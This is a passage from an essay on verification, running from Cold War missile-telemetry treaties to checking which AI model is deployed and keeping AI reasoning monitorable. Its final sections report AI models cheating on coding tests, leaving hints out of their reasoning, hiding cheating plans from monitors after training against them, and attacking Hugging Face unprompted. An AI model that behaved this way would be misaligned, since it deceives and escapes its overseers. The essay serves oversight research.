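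Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination the dead zone. Detecting cheating there requires close inspection, but close inspection reveals too much.

Permitted and limited versions of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In the 1960s the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile programme, so when the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, it asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were going into silos, while space rockets had grown larger and remained at well-known launch sites. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put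 the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of talks on these weapons failed.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 cases and found strong support for their theory in 23. But they scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and only five cases fall in the dead zone, which weakens the evidence. One of the five is motor vehicles, where there may be no treaty simply because nobody wanted one. They also rate cruise missiles as easy to distinguish because no civilian aircraft looks much like one, but the negotiators' difficulty was telling nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones. Whether a technology is distinguishable therefore depends on what a particular agreement permits and limits.

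They place AI in the dead zone, arguing that military and civilian AI would look alike from outside and that governments would refuse the access needed to tell them apart, because the same technology will be built into so many other systems. They suggest that states limit how AI is used, even though a violation would then be discovered only after it had done damage.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), are more optimistic about a different kind of rule, one that governs the computations inside data centres. They think governments can't yet verify such rules but could within a few years of serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and add a facility that both sides had checked, where computers could test compliance without exposing the underlying data. If that worked, inspections would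 reveal less, and integration would be a smaller obstacle. Harack and colleagues agree with Vaynman and Volpe that detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify.

### Hardware that can serve a model but not train one

A data centre that answers users' questions and one that trains a new model can look identical in a satellite image, but they differ in how much their chips have to communicate. Both spread a large model over a group of closely linked chips. Groups that serve users can work almost independently, while groups that train a model together have to keep combining their changes to the weights. A regulator could therefore allow fast connections inside each group and cap the connections between groups.

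Some invented figures give an idea of the gap. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each and every group has an outside link of one gigabit per second. Sending a full set of changes after each update would take

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 1.25 × 10⁸ bytes per second = 16,000 seconds,

or nearly four and a half hours. At that rate a training run of 100,000 updates would need about 50 years. The same link could carry some twenty million words of text per second, far more than one group could write.

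Better training methods narrow the gap. Groups can make hundreds of updates separately before combining results, and compress what they send. If they combined results every 500 updates and compressed the data fourfold, the 50 years would become about nine days, though training might suffer somewhat. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that training spread over many sites will lose little efficiency. The regulator could respond by lowering the cap a thousandfold, which would turn the nine days back into 25 years and still let the link carry about 20,000 words per second.

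The larger weakness is in the training after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes many attempts at each task. This is inference, so hardware built for serving does it well, and the resulting text passes easily through a narrow link. One large group of chips could then update the weights. Most of OpenAI's recent gains came from this stage, so a cap on connections would restrict pretraining far more than the work that now improves models most.

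An inspector would also have to go inside to see the difference, and technicians can replace cables and switches. Seals or cameras could make such a change visible, as the covers on the B-1 were meant to do, but they would need the same upkeep. A chip with one model's weights built permanently into its circuits would be more strictly limited. It could not train or run any other model, but its owner would have to replace it to use a better one.

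### Confirming which model is in use

After an independent evaluator tests a model and finds it acceptable, the developer could deploy a different one under the same name. The evaluator can guard against this by recording a fingerprint of the weights during the test, and an inspector can later check it against the file on the developer's servers.

A match shows that the tested file is on the server, but the server may be using another file to answer users. Some chips can help by recording a fingerprint of what they load and signing it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. But the inspector has to trust the manufacturer, and still has to find out whether the developer runs other chips that don't produce these signed fingerprints.

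A fingerprint also has no tolerance for small changes. SALT II, by contrast, treated a land-based missile as a new type if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5% from a tested one. Developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which would break the fingerprint match even if the model behaved almost identically. A 5% rule for weights wouldn't solve this, because a small change to the weights can change behaviour a great deal. Regulators would need another rule for deciding which changes require a new evaluation.

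Recomputing outputs is a check on what the system did. The developer logs each request, the answer and the random numbers used to produce it. An inspector picks logged answers at random and runs the same requests through the evaluated weights. Small rounding differences between chips mean that the results may not match exactly, so the inspector has to allow a margin. If a fraction f of the answers came from another model and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of picking at least one is

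1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the developer substitutes 1% of answers, an inspector who checks 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one substitution. If the developer substitutes only one answer in 10,000, the inspector needs to check about 30,000 for the same chance. The method covers only what is in the log, so a developer could run an unapproved model on undeclared machines. Counting chips would matter for that reason, as counting silos did.

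People outside the company could also send the same questions to the deployed system and the evaluated model and compare the answers statistically. They wouldn't need access to the weights if someone trustworthy ran the evaluated model, but a developer that recognised the testers could give them the evaluated model while giving other users a different one.

### Labels and functional limits

Even a perfect identity check would show only which model is running now. Most differences between AI models are easy to reverse, so they are more like strakelets than sealed bomb bays. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, but researchers have repeatedly undone such training in models with published weights, using modest amounts of data and computation. A version number or an instruction to behave safely is even easier to change.

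Copying makes this worse. To turn 31 tankers back into bombers, Soviet engineers would have had to repeat the work 31 times, with satellites passing overhead. Someone who removes a model's restrictions only has to do it once and can then copy the file as often as storage allows. Inspectors who found and deleted one copy could not know whether it was the last.

The best reply is that the treaties only needed conversion to be slow and visible enough for the other side to respond, not impossible. Some limits can be built into the model itself. If a developer leaves dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the gap is harder to fill than a trained refusal is to remove, although outsiders would need commitments to the training data before they could believe the material was left out. A model designed so that it can't do long reasoning without writing it down would have another functional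 difference. Neither limit helps much against an owner with plenty of data and training chips, so the stronger form of the reply applies the limit to the place where the model runs.

If the weights stay in data centres equipped only for serving, anyone who wants to pretrain a successor has to rebuild the hardware, and anyone who wants to retrain the model freely has to get the weights out. Inspectors could watch for both. SALT II similarly limited a silo's volume instead of trying to see the missile inside. The narrow links would also slow theft, since sending a two-terabyte model through a single one-megabit-per-second link takes about six months. A thousand such links in parallel would take under five hours, so the bandwidth cap would have to cover all traffic leaving the building. The cap would not help with a model whose weights are already public.

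## Limits on encrypting missile telemetry

Observers checked SALT II's limits on reentry vehicles and throw-weight by monitoring test flights, and much of their evidence was telemetry, which the side running the test could encrypt. Negotiators therefore had to decide how much of it each side could encrypt. SALT II, signed in 1979, left that judgment largely to the side running the test, while the 1991 START treaty specified what each side had to supply.

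### What a listener learns from a test

Telemetry includes readings such as acceleration and fuel flow. Engineers depend on them because little of the missile survives the flight. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979), an article in the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, reported that a long-range missile test used about 50 channels. According to the Congressional Research Service, an outsider who intercepts them can learn the missile's launch weight and throw-weight, how long its engines burned, and how often it manoeuvred to release a reentry vehicle.

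No channel carries the throw-weight itself, so the listener has to calculate it. A rocket's thrust is the rate at which it burns fuel multiplied by the speed of its exhaust, and its mass is its thrust divided by its acceleration. Suppose, with invented figures, that the last stage burns 100 kg of fuel a second, that the exhaust leaves at 3,000 metres per second, and that the onboard instruments show an acceleration of 50 m/s² just before the engine stops. Then

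thrust = 100 × 3,000 = 300,000 newtons

mass = 300,000 ÷ 50 = 6,000 kg.

If the empty stage weighs 2,000 kg, the throw-weight is the remaining 4,000 kg. The listener can estimate the exhaust speed from the type of propellant, and the weight of the empty stage from its size. Fuel flow is harder to estimate. A missile with twice the thrust and twice the mass accelerates at the same rate, so the listener can't work out the missile's mass from acceleration alone. An American official told Robinson that if the Soviet Union encrypted the fuel-flow channel, the United States would have difficulty determining a missile's range, launch weight and throw-weight.

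Acceleration readings also help count warheads. Suppose the device that carries the reentry vehicles weighs 4,000 kg fully loaded and its engine produces 12,000 newtons of thrust, so it accelerates at 3 m/s². After it releases a 400 kg reentry vehicle, the engine pushes only 3,600 kg and acceleration jumps to about 3.3 m/s². The size of the jump gives the weight of the reentry vehicle. If the device manoeuvres but releases nothing, the listener sees no jump but can still count the manoeuvre, as SALT II's rules required.

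### The encoded tests of 1978

By July 1977, before telemetry encryption became a public dispute, President Carter's senior advisers had decided to press for a ban on every way of denying telemetry, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. The ban would have covered encryption as well as encapsulation, which means recording the readings on board and recovering the recording afterwards. Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, reserved judgment on whether to put the proposal to Moscow then.

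On 29 July 1978 the Soviet Union tested an SS-18 missile (Soviet designation RS-20) and encrypted much of its telemetry. When Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, visited Moscow in October, the Soviet side rejected a fairly mild American proposal. *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating* (Beecher, 1978), in the *Boston Globe*, reported that the proposal would have specified in writing which test data each side could and could not encrypt. Vance wrote to President Carter that he had told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, of his disappointment at "backward movement" on telemetry (*Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, 1978).

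After this refusal Turner called for a total ban on encoding. He warned the White House that without a ban he would have to tell the Senate, which had to approve the treaty, how hard the treaty would be to verify. Officials told the *New York Times* that other agencies doubted the value of a firm stand, and some of Carter's aides accused Turner of hurting the chances of a treaty by exaggerating the importance of the data. The newspaper's report, *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979), doesn't name the aides or give their technical reasons.

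Vance met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva just before Christmas. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* called the coding of test data perhaps the most difficult remaining problem. The Americans had stopped asking for a list of permitted and forbidden data and now wanted Gromyko to accept the principle that neither side would deny telemetry when this impeded verification. The *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) describes the session on 22 December. Gromyko insisted that the Soviet draft already contained an obligation and said that disputes about it could go to the Standing Consultative Commission, the US-Soviet body that dealt with compliance. But he had not conceded that denying telemetry could ever impede verification, and the Soviets had maintained that telemetry was irrelevant to it. Vance wanted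 that concession because without it the Soviets could accept the principle and go on encrypting, on the grounds that encryption never impeded verification.

The next day, in a private session, Vance told Gromyko that encryption like that of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko did not contradict him, accepted the modified text and said he would recommend it to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body. Vance reported this in a second *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978). The two sides came no closer than this to an agreed example of forbidden encryption. Gromyko's silence is weak evidence of consent, since a diplomat can have many reasons for letting a statement pass.

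On 21 December, while the two men were in Geneva, the Soviet Union had tested another SS-18 and again transmitted in code. The administration warned Moscow that this test was an example of what the new provision would ban. Moscow had not replied by the end of January. American officials were already telling reporters that the provision did not specify which information was necessary for monitoring, so Moscow might keep withholding important data about new missiles.

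### Encryption that "impedes verification"

The wording stayed much the same in the treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979. *SALT II Text* lets each party transmit telemetry as it likes, including in encrypted form, but neither may deliberately deny telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification" of compliance with the treaty. A separate understanding confirms that the general ban on deliberate concealment extends to testing.

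There was a reasonable case for allowing some encryption. SALT II did not limit missile accuracy, and Soviet negotiators said they should be free to encrypt accuracy data. Encrypting only that data would deprive the other side of military intelligence without preventing it from checking any limit. A complete ban would have given each side a good deal of information that the treaty did not entitle it to.

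An honest tester who encoded accuracy data to protect it was hard to tell apart from one who was hiding a breach, because both would send some channels in clear and some in code. According to Robinson, the Soviet Union used a one-time code, which never reused a key and was practically impossible to break. Listeners might notice that the fuel-flow readings had disappeared from the channels they could still read, but they could not tell whether the tester had encoded the readings, stopped taking them or stored them on board. In Zlotnick's terms, a coded channel had a likelihood ratio not far from 1, because an honest tester with accuracy data to protect would produce one too.

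The country conducting the test therefore decided what to encode, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The other side could object, but to prove its case it had to show that readings it could not see mattered to one of the treaty's limits. Under SALT II, such complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which could consider ambiguous situations and receive information the parties volunteered, but could not order a country to hand over a key.

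Edward Rowny, a general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, called the compromise a "Catch 22". In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he recalls that the Soviet side promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, then refused to include the provisions he wanted, which made the promise meaningless. This overstates the point a little, because SALT II limited changes in throw-weight and capped reentry vehicles, so some telemetry was plainly relevant to it. But Rowny was right on the narrower point that the treaty didn't state which measurements those limits required. The proposal that Moscow had rejected in October would have dealt with that.

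A list would have had a drawback for the Americans too, because naming the channels they needed would have shown Moscow which measurements they couldn't get another way. One official told Robinson that the United States had a secret method of determining a missile's accuracy without telemetry. A government with several such methods might hesitate to publish a list whose omissions could hint at them.

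A country could also withhold data without encrypting it. By Robinson's account, the Soviet Union was developing what American officials called a tape bucket. The missile would record its readings during each part of the flight and, after the stage separated, eject the recording in a capsule that came down by parachute, so outsiders would have no signal to intercept. An official said in April 1979 that the draft treaty did not specifically rule this out. The signed text bans deliberate denial of telemetry and gives encryption as an example, so it could be read to cover capsules, but the ban applied only if the denial impeded verification.

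### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the treaty argued that telemetry was only one of several sources of information. *The Battle Over Verification* (Bennett and Kupperman, 1979) pairs two opposing newspaper articles. In one, Paul Bennett of the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that each Soviet missile went through about two dozen test flights, and that the reentry vehicles came down within range of a powerful American radar in the Aleutian Islands. By tracking them, the radar could count warheads and help analysts calculate throw-weight. Other radars and heat-sensing satellites watched the ascent. Charles Kupperman of the Committee on the Present Danger, which opposed the treaty, replied that the rules on encryption depended on trusting the Soviet Union.

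Both could cite the American listening stations in Iran, which had followed Soviet tests at low altitude soon after launch until the United States lost them early in 1979. Kupperman thought that without them the United States could hardly verify the power of Soviet boosters or their throw-weight. Bennett accepted that the loss made several measurements less certain but expected better equipment in Turkey, specially fitted aircraft and eventually satellites to make up for it. The Aleutian radar couldn't fill the gap entirely, since it tracked the end of a flight and the disputed readings came from the beginning. With fewer stations near the launch site, the telemetry the United States could still intercept became more important, and so did the Soviet right to encode it.

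The better defence of SALT II was that monitoring would be harder without it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) concluded that the treaty improved American monitoring overall, because the Soviet Union could otherwise conceal and deceive without restraint. The committee expected to monitor most of the numerical limits with high or high-moderate confidence, and most of the limits on weapon characteristics with high to moderate confidence. It also conceded much of the critics' case. It expected the Soviet Union to push every ambiguity as far as possible and to continue nearly all its existing concealment, and it noted that the treaty allowed some changes of practice that could impede monitoring.

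The committee had some evidence that complaints could work. When the Soviet Union expanded its concealment activities under SALT I, the United States pursued the matter vigorously in the Standing Consultative Commission, and the expansion stopped. Robinson similarly reported that Moscow had stopped encrypting telemetry after an earlier American complaint, until the tests of 1978. So the commission could sometimes restrain a government that wanted to keep the treaty process going. But the second encoded SS-18 test took place during talks about such tests, which suggests that the restraint was weak.

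*SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979) reported that Senator John Glenn, whose view on verification carried particular weight in the Senate, was considering a reservation asking both sides to agree voluntarily not to encrypt telemetry. If that failed, the United States might encrypt whatever the Soviet Union encrypted. It could do so without settling the argument over relevance or proving a Soviet breach, but both sides would have known less. Barry Goldwater, a conservative senator, came to regard the treaty as verifiable and still intended to vote against it, so a better telemetry clause would not have won over every opponent.

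The dispute continued after both countries had pledged to observe the unratified treaty. In *Violating SALT*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, charged that the Soviet Union had for years encrypted much of its missile telemetry in violation of SALT I and of Brezhnev's commitment to comply with SALT II. It also accused Moscow of jamming American satellites during missile tests. Heritage was campaigning for an American anti-satellite weapon, so it had reason to put the charge strongly, but it called these practices violations only to the extent that they interfered with verification. No stronger charge was possible under the 1979 wording, which did not ban encryption itself.

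### START I's list

With a few stated exceptions, START I required each country to broadcast all the telemetry it collected during a flight test of a long-range missile, and banned encrypting it, jamming it, sending it in a narrow beam or storing it in capsules. Encryption outside the exceptions was itself a violation, which anyone with a receiver could detect. An observer no longer had to show that a coded channel concealed something important.

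The treaty also required the testing side to help the other side interpret the telemetry it had received. Even an unencrypted signal is a stream of ones and zeros that means little to someone who doesn't know how the sender has arranged it. Suppose that the seventeenth number in each repeating block of data, called a frame, is acceleration, and that one unit stands for 0.2 m/s². The number 150 in that position then means 30 m/s², but without this information a listener can't tell whether it refers to acceleration or to the temperature of a valve. The treaty's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* therefore specified what each side had to hand over within 65 days of a test.

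| What the testing side supplied | What the receiving side could do with it |
|---|---|
| Tapes of all the telemetry broadcast, with a summary of each tape that identified any gaps | Fill in what its own receivers had missed |
| The layout of the data and the methods of encoding it | Turn the signal back into the numbers recorded on board |
| Names, positions and conversion factors for the readings that show acceleration, stage separation and the release of reentry vehicles | Turn those numbers into physical quantities |
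| A calculated profile of the missile's acceleration, at least five values a second, precise to better than 0.1 m/s² | Check its own estimates of throw-weight and of real and simulated releases |

The third row shows how the two governments resolved their 1978 dispute. They agreed before any test which readings were relevant to the treaty's limits, and the tester had to explain only those readings. It also had to broadcast telemetry from inside the reentry vehicles, but it didn't have to explain that data or even its layout. This protected some of the most sensitive information about the warheads.

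The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, an official American commentary, confirms that the treaty did not require any particular measurement on board the missile. But a party could not avoid providing an acceleration profile by leaving a measurement out. In the unlikely case that nobody had made a relevant measurement, the tester had to supply a profile based on its engineers' estimates.

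The tester could also forge the tapes. Since it had to broadcast the data as well as deliver the tapes, the receiving side could compare the two wherever its own stations had picked up the signal. The drafters extended this check to the part of reentry when hot air around the vehicle forms a layer of charged particles that blocks radio. Either side could record the readings on board during this blackout and hand over any recording it recovered. Where possible, the vehicle also had to broadcast its readings before and after the blackout, along with some of those recorded during it. According to the commentary, these broadcasts helped the other side confirm that the tapes were authentic.

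The exceptions were narrow and explicit. Each party could encrypt telemetry from missile types it had retired, and from no more than two tests a year of a single existing type. It had to name that type at least 30 days before the first encrypted test and could not switch to another until it retired the first. Even then, it could encrypt only data about the front section, which carries the payload, and only after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. It could never encrypt data about the stages or the device that released the reentry vehicles, which shows throw-weight and warhead numbers. Another exception let the United States keep recording reentry-vehicle data on board its old Minuteman II throughout the flight, because redesigning the missile would have been difficult and expensive.

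Each country had to demonstrate its tapes and playback machines to the other, and later agreed to supply and install the machines on the other's territory at its own expense. The supplier also had to provide technical manuals, but did not have to translate them. If tapes arrived incomplete or unreadable, the sender had 30 days after a complaint to explain the fault or, if possible, send new copies. Neither side could pass the machines or manuals to other countries, or to anyone whose official duties under the treaty did not require them, and the public had no right to the information on the tapes.

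The two governments also kept amending the protocol. The treaty's joint commission extended the original deadline for the tapes from 50 days to 65. The published text includes changes from at least six of the commission's agreements, on subjects from the description of encrypted tapes to training and spare parts. A list of technical data goes out of date as equipment changes, and the commission could revise it without renegotiating the treaty.

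START I avoided the arguments of 1978 partly because it was better drafted and partly because Soviet policy had changed. Moscow had refused a list in 1978 but accepted a far more demanding one in 1991, in the last months of the Soviet Union, when it also accepted inspectors at its missile bases. Both governments had separately announced that they would stop encrypting and jamming test data 120 days after signing, before the treaty required it. A government determined to hide its tests would have found reasons to reject the protocol or ignore it, though its violations would have been much easier to demonstrate.

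### New START's smaller exchange

New START again allowed encryption for most tests. The United States and Russia agreed to exchange telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five a year. Russia had strongly resisted any exchange, arguing that it was testing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones, so an equal exchange would reveal far more about Russia's forces. The United States insisted on some exchange, and the dispute began to ease in January 2010, after the White House sent the national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to Moscow.

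Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, said that the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify New START. The treaty did not limit throw-weight or use the number of reentry vehicles in a missile's tests to decide how many warheads to count for that missile. Without those two rules, a listener had no violation to look for in the telemetry. The exchange of telemetry instead gave each side some general understanding of the other's forces.

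The treaty's telemetry annex, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes, reflects this more modest purpose. If a country might share the data from a planned launch, it had to announce the radio frequencies in advance and could not encrypt the telemetry or block access to it. It could hide the signal from any other launch by any method. The annex excluded data from reentry vehicles. It kept START I's requirement that the tester explain the layout and encoding of the data, but dropped the requirement to identify the readings for acceleration and warhead release and supply their conversion factors. A recipient could therefore recover the numbers on the tape without necessarily knowing what each one measured.

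Under New START, the testing side proposed which launches to share, so it could offer tests of familiar missiles and encrypt those of new ones. This flaw was tolerable because none of the treaty's limits depended on the data, but it would have been serious in START I. A treaty that restored a limit on throw-weight would need much of START I's list again, because the testing side could easily leave the test needed to check that limit out of the five launches it shared.

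The three treaties suggest that parties drafting a duty not to conceal should settle which limits they need to check, work out what evidence each limit requires, and list that evidence before the first test, along with whatever the other side needs to read it. A general ban on impeding verification is still useful against methods of concealment that nobody has thought of, as the tape bucket showed, but it is a poor substitute for the list. START I's acceleration profile suggests that the duty should cover producing the evidence as well as leaving it readable. This matters for signals that can dwindle without anyone encrypting them, such as an AI model's written reasoning.

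## Keeping an AI model's written reasoning readable

An AI model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working toward an answer, can show things that the answer doesn't, such as a plan to pass a software test by tampering with it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The chain of thought is some of the best evidence for this, but models write it to help them solve problems rather than to inform readers.

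### Why models write out their reasoning

Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer handles text in short pieces called tokens. To choose each new token, it computes activations layer by layer from the bottom of the stack to the top. It then adds the token to the text and starts again from the bottom. A layer can use results from the layers below it, including their results for earlier tokens. But results from a higher layer can reach a lower one only through the written token.

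This limits how many steps a model can take in sequence before it writes something down. Adding a thousand numbers takes few sequential steps, because the model can add them in pairs all at once, then add those sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. A chain of deductions can't be split up this way, since each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose a puzzle takes 300 such steps and a model can manage 60 in one pass. The model then has to write down its progress at least four times before it can answer.

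Reinforcement learning teaches models to use this written working memory well, because rewarding right answers strengthens whatever kind of writing leads to them. The writing is mostly in ordinary language because the models first learned to predict text written by people.

### Measuring how much can stay unwritten

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through anything people can read. To measure it, they break the model's arithmetic into simple operations on one or two numbers and count how many must happen one after another. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step.

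The paper's smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer takes two steps because it multiplies and then applies a simple function. The second takes four because it multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds, and applies the function. The output takes three because it multiplies and then adds four numbers in two rounds. The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

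For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the depth is at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the longest text the model can handle, the limit is 11,662. Doubling the length adds only 20 steps to the limit, so in an ordinary transformer depth comes almost entirely from the layers.

These figures are upper bounds, because nobody can check every possible way of doing the same calculation to find the shortest. The researchers also published a program that computes a bound in seconds. Its bounds are about 28% higher than the ones they calculated by hand, which is tolerable because an upper bound should err on the high side.

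Other designs can be far deeper. The first row of the table below gives the Gemma figure, and the remaining rows are multiples of it, included as illustrations rather than measurements.

| Design | What carries the reasoning forward | Approximate opaque depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | A written token after each pass | 11,700 |
| Looped transformer, two loops | Activations go through the same layers twice before each token | 23,300 |
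| Latent chain of thought, 1,000 steps | Activations from each pass feed the next, with no text in between | 11.7 million |
| Unreadable memory kept between requests | Stored activations that the model can keep revising | No fixed limit |

The second, third and fourth rows are forms of latent reasoning, in which a model carries out several steps in its activations without writing them as text.

How much of a model's computation is hidden depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text and revises it over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the depth of its hidden computation is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't interpret the intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can.

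Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a rule for settling such questions before training. A point in the computation counts as readable if the model learned in pretraining to produce material there that people can understand, including code and images. The developer must also not add new kinds of output at that point or use the old ones to encode something else. The last condition would rule out training a model to encode its activations as English words and decode them on the next pass, because the words' ordinary meaning would be irrelevant.

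An inspector could apply this rule to a design on paper, but the rule ignores the effects of ordinary training after pretraining. If reinforcement learning turned a model's written reasoning into gibberish, its depth would stay the same. A low depth therefore shows only that a model has little room for unwritten reasoning.

### Whether hard tasks still need the text

In July 2025, some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued for preserving models' written reasoning as evidence of what the models are doing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) wrote that models need to write out their reasoning for hard tasks, that this text often reveals what they are doing, and that developers' training choices can preserve or destroy this evidence. They called the opportunity to monitor it fragile and recommended using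 other safety methods as well, since monitoring would miss some misbehaviour.

The argument from need depends on which tasks are dangerous. Korbak and colleagues thought that many of the worst harms would take long planning, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers without being noticed. If the planning is too long for one pass through the model, some of it has to appear in the text. They acknowledged that some dangerous acts need little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust models with important work, and that a model may write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

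The amount of reasoning that fits in one pass has since grown quickly. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before it could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

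Most of this jump probably came from making better use of similar depth rather than from adding depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he attributes the growth in what models can do without written reasoning to better pretraining.

A fixed cap on depth would therefore become less effective over time, as would a fixed cap on training compute, because each year's models could do more within the same limit. Regulators would also have to test directly what a model can solve without writing out its reasoning.

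### What the text reveals

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning matches what drove its answer by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and an accurate account would say so. When Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of these cases. Researchers can also edit the reasoning partway through. If the final answer rarely changes, the written reasoning probably had little effect on it.

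Anthropic's result shows that the text is often incomplete, but a model can easily use a hint without writing about it, so omitted hints are weak evidence about the text on tasks too long for one pass. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats monitorability as a practical alternative to asking for complete accounts. It measures two parts of monitorability, legibility (whether people can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text includes the steps that led to the answer).

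Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study from December 2025, built a much broader set of tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) counts 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each, a second AI model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and has to work something out about the first model. The evaluations fall into three types, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses examples of each:

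- Intervention tests change the model's input, for instance by adding a hint to a science question, and the monitor has to spot the influence.
- Process tests check how a model solved a problem, for instance by asking the monitor which theorems it used.
- Outcome-property tests check for a feature of the answer, such as a claim to have finished a task when essential information was missing.

The score is the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. A monitor that caught 90% and cleared 80% would also score 0.72, but its alarms would be much weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 instead of 8 in Zlotnick's formula. An inspector would want to see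 both rates separately.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor. A company could get better oversight by letting its models reason for longer, though this would use more computation. The monitor doesn't need to be as capable as the model it watches. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, an earlier OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that GPT-4o was effective at catching the stronger o3-mini exploiting flaws in its coding tasks by reading its reasoning.

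A model's written reasoning also helps after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

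More recent evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol overall, and that OpenAI found no sign of the model concealing one line of reasoning inside another. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. An alarm from a monitor is still strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of safety than it was, because the monitor is more likely to miss something.

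In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the data from its tests (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Outsiders can now run the tests on models whose reasoning they can read, which excludes most of the leading ones. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies let customers see, reports that OpenAI supplied only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic could show the reasoning or a summary, but its most capable models showed neither by default.

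### Training that leaves the text alone

Korbak and colleagues described several ways that training could make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. A developer might grade the reasoning directly, for instance by rewarding short or inoffensive text. Grading only the answers can also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both and habits learned for one can spread to the other. Even if the reasoning isn't graded, enough reinforcement learning might make it drift from ordinary English. In the 2025 tests, Guan and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning used up to that point hadn't materially reduced monitorability.

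Directly grading a model's written reasoning is the best-understood danger, and also the most tempting, because penalising plans to cheat is the obvious response when a monitor finds them. Baker and colleagues found that heavy training against the monitor could remove these plans from the text while the cheating continued. The developer then knows less about what the model is doing.

OpenAI therefore has a rule against supervising the reasoning text in training. Pachocki explains that if developers reward only the result, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. The company hid the raw reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users partly because text shown to the public would eventually have to look presentable. It also wanted to stop competitors from training their models on the text, but Pachocki says that monitorability mattered more.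 Korbak and colleagues saw the same danger in publishing the text but took no position on whether developers should publish it.

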